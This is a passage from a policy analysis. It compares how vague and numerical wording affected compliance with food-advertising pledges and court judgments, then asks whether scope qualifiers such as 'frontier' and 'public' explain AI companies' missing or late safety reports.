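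The study can't show how much of the decline the pledge caused. Companies that hadn't joined also cut their advertising on children's programmes by 87 percent, and children were watching less traditional television. The pledge was easier to keep than it sounds, because the industry set the nutrition criteria. In 2022, about half of the member companies' food and drink advertisements on children's programmes were still for products that exceeded federal guidelines on fat, sugar or salt.

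Other countries allow a rough comparison of vague and numerical wording. New Zealand's advertising code applied to advertisements that "target" children, and the complaints board decided what that meant by considering the product, presentation and audience. The board ruled on 16 complaints under the code and found that only one advertisement targeted children, according to *Food Advertising to Children in New Zealand*. Some of the other 15 may well have been aimed at adults, but the vague test made it hard to show that any of them targeted children.

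Companies in Canada had promised not to advertise certain products when children made up at least 35 percent of the audience. *The effectiveness of the food and beverage industry's self-established uniform nutrition criteria* identified 32 apparent breaches in a sample from May 2016, including 16 advertisements for chocolate bars. Companies apparently broke the pledge despite its numerical threshold, but the threshold allowed researchers to identify these cases using only audience data.

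Numerical thresholds help less when each company picks its own. *Benchmarking the Nutrition-Related Policies and Commitments of Major Food Companies in Australia* found that Mars applied its restrictions when children were 25 percent of the audience, while Kellogg's and PepsiCo applied theirs at 50 percent. The September 2023 White House commitments create a similar problem, because each company's threshold is its own best model.

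The best evidence that precise wording can improve compliance comes from the European Court of Human Rights. The court usually leaves governments to decide how to fix a violation, but in some judgments it specifies what they should do. *Directing Compliance?* (Stiansen, 2019) compares how long governments took to comply with the two kinds of judgment.

Stiansen found that governments complied about two years sooner when the court gave specific instructions. This estimate comes from matching judgments on characteristics such as the type of violation and the capacity of the country's bureaucracy, which left 252 cases, 134 of them with instructions, and then making further statistical adjustments. In the raw data, governments took 4.4 years longer to comply when they had instructions, but that figure is misleading because the court tends to give instructions in difficult cases.

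The benefit of specific instructions depended on how well a country's elections, courts, media and civil society could hold the government to account. Where these were weakest, the instructions made almost no difference. They saved 1.7 years at the median level of accountability and about 3.7 years at the highest, although that last estimate is very uncertain.

Matching can't rule out differences that Stiansen didn't measure, and a binding judgment against a government differs greatly from a company's voluntary promise. The court also clarified what governments had to do, rather than which cases its judgments covered. Still, the results suggest that better wording would help most if someone had the power to act on a breach. The AI pledges had little enforcement beyond bad publicity, so precise wording alone might have changed less than critics hoped.

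### Cause, excuse or obstacle to proof

A scope qualifier can matter in three ways. It can lead a company to skip a report because the company believes the pledge doesn't require one. It can give the company an excuse when it skipped the report for other reasons. And it can prevent critics from proving a breach, whatever the company's reason. The evidence for these roles differs a good deal between releases.

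| Release | Cause of the omission or delay | Excuse afterwards | Obstacle to proving a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | Possibly "public" | Yes, "public" | "Public" and the lack of a deadline |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No good evidence | "Experimental", which isn't in the pledge | Mainly the lack of a deadline |
| GPT-4.1 | Possibly "frontier" | Yes, "frontier" | Yes, the two readings of "current" |
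| Grok 4 | No evidence | No | The lack of a deadline |

The evidence that a qualifier caused a delay is slightly better for Deep Research than for the others. OpenAI told Mowshowitz that it did not have to share its safety results until it widened access, and it then published the card the day it widened access. OpenAI seems to have been following a rule, although it explained the rule only after the launch.

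For GPT-4.1, "frontier" certainly served as an excuse, but it is much harder to tell whether it also caused OpenAI to skip the report. OpenAI's spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The spokesperson could have given that answer whether OpenAI had studied the pledge and concluded that it owed no report, or had skipped the report to save time and looked for a justification later. OpenAI later gave more reasons, including a comparison with o3, which came out after GPT-4.1. Reasons added after a decision are slightly more typical of an excuse, but companies also often explain sound decisions badly.

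The third role has the strongest support. Whether GPT-4.1 was in scope depends on how one reads "current", and no one has the authority to decide. Clearer wording would have settled the argument, but it wouldn't necessarily have produced a report. If the drafters had limited the pledge to models that beat everything on the market on their release date, OpenAI would have had an even better reason not to publish a report.

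Qualifiers may still affect whether companies report, but there are too few releases to tell. Up to the end of 2025, one of the two listed models that OpenAI had called not frontier had a report on launch day (50 percent), compared with 8 of the other 12 releases (67 percent). If OpenAI had published a card for GPT-4.1 on time, the first figure would have been 100 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 17 points by the usual statistical standard, a study would need about 136 releases in each group, and the leading companies haven't released that many major models.

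Internal records would be more useful than a larger sample. If OpenAI has a document from before 14 April 2025 in which staff discuss whether the White House pledge covered GPT-4.1, it could show whether "frontier" was the reason for the decision or a later justification.
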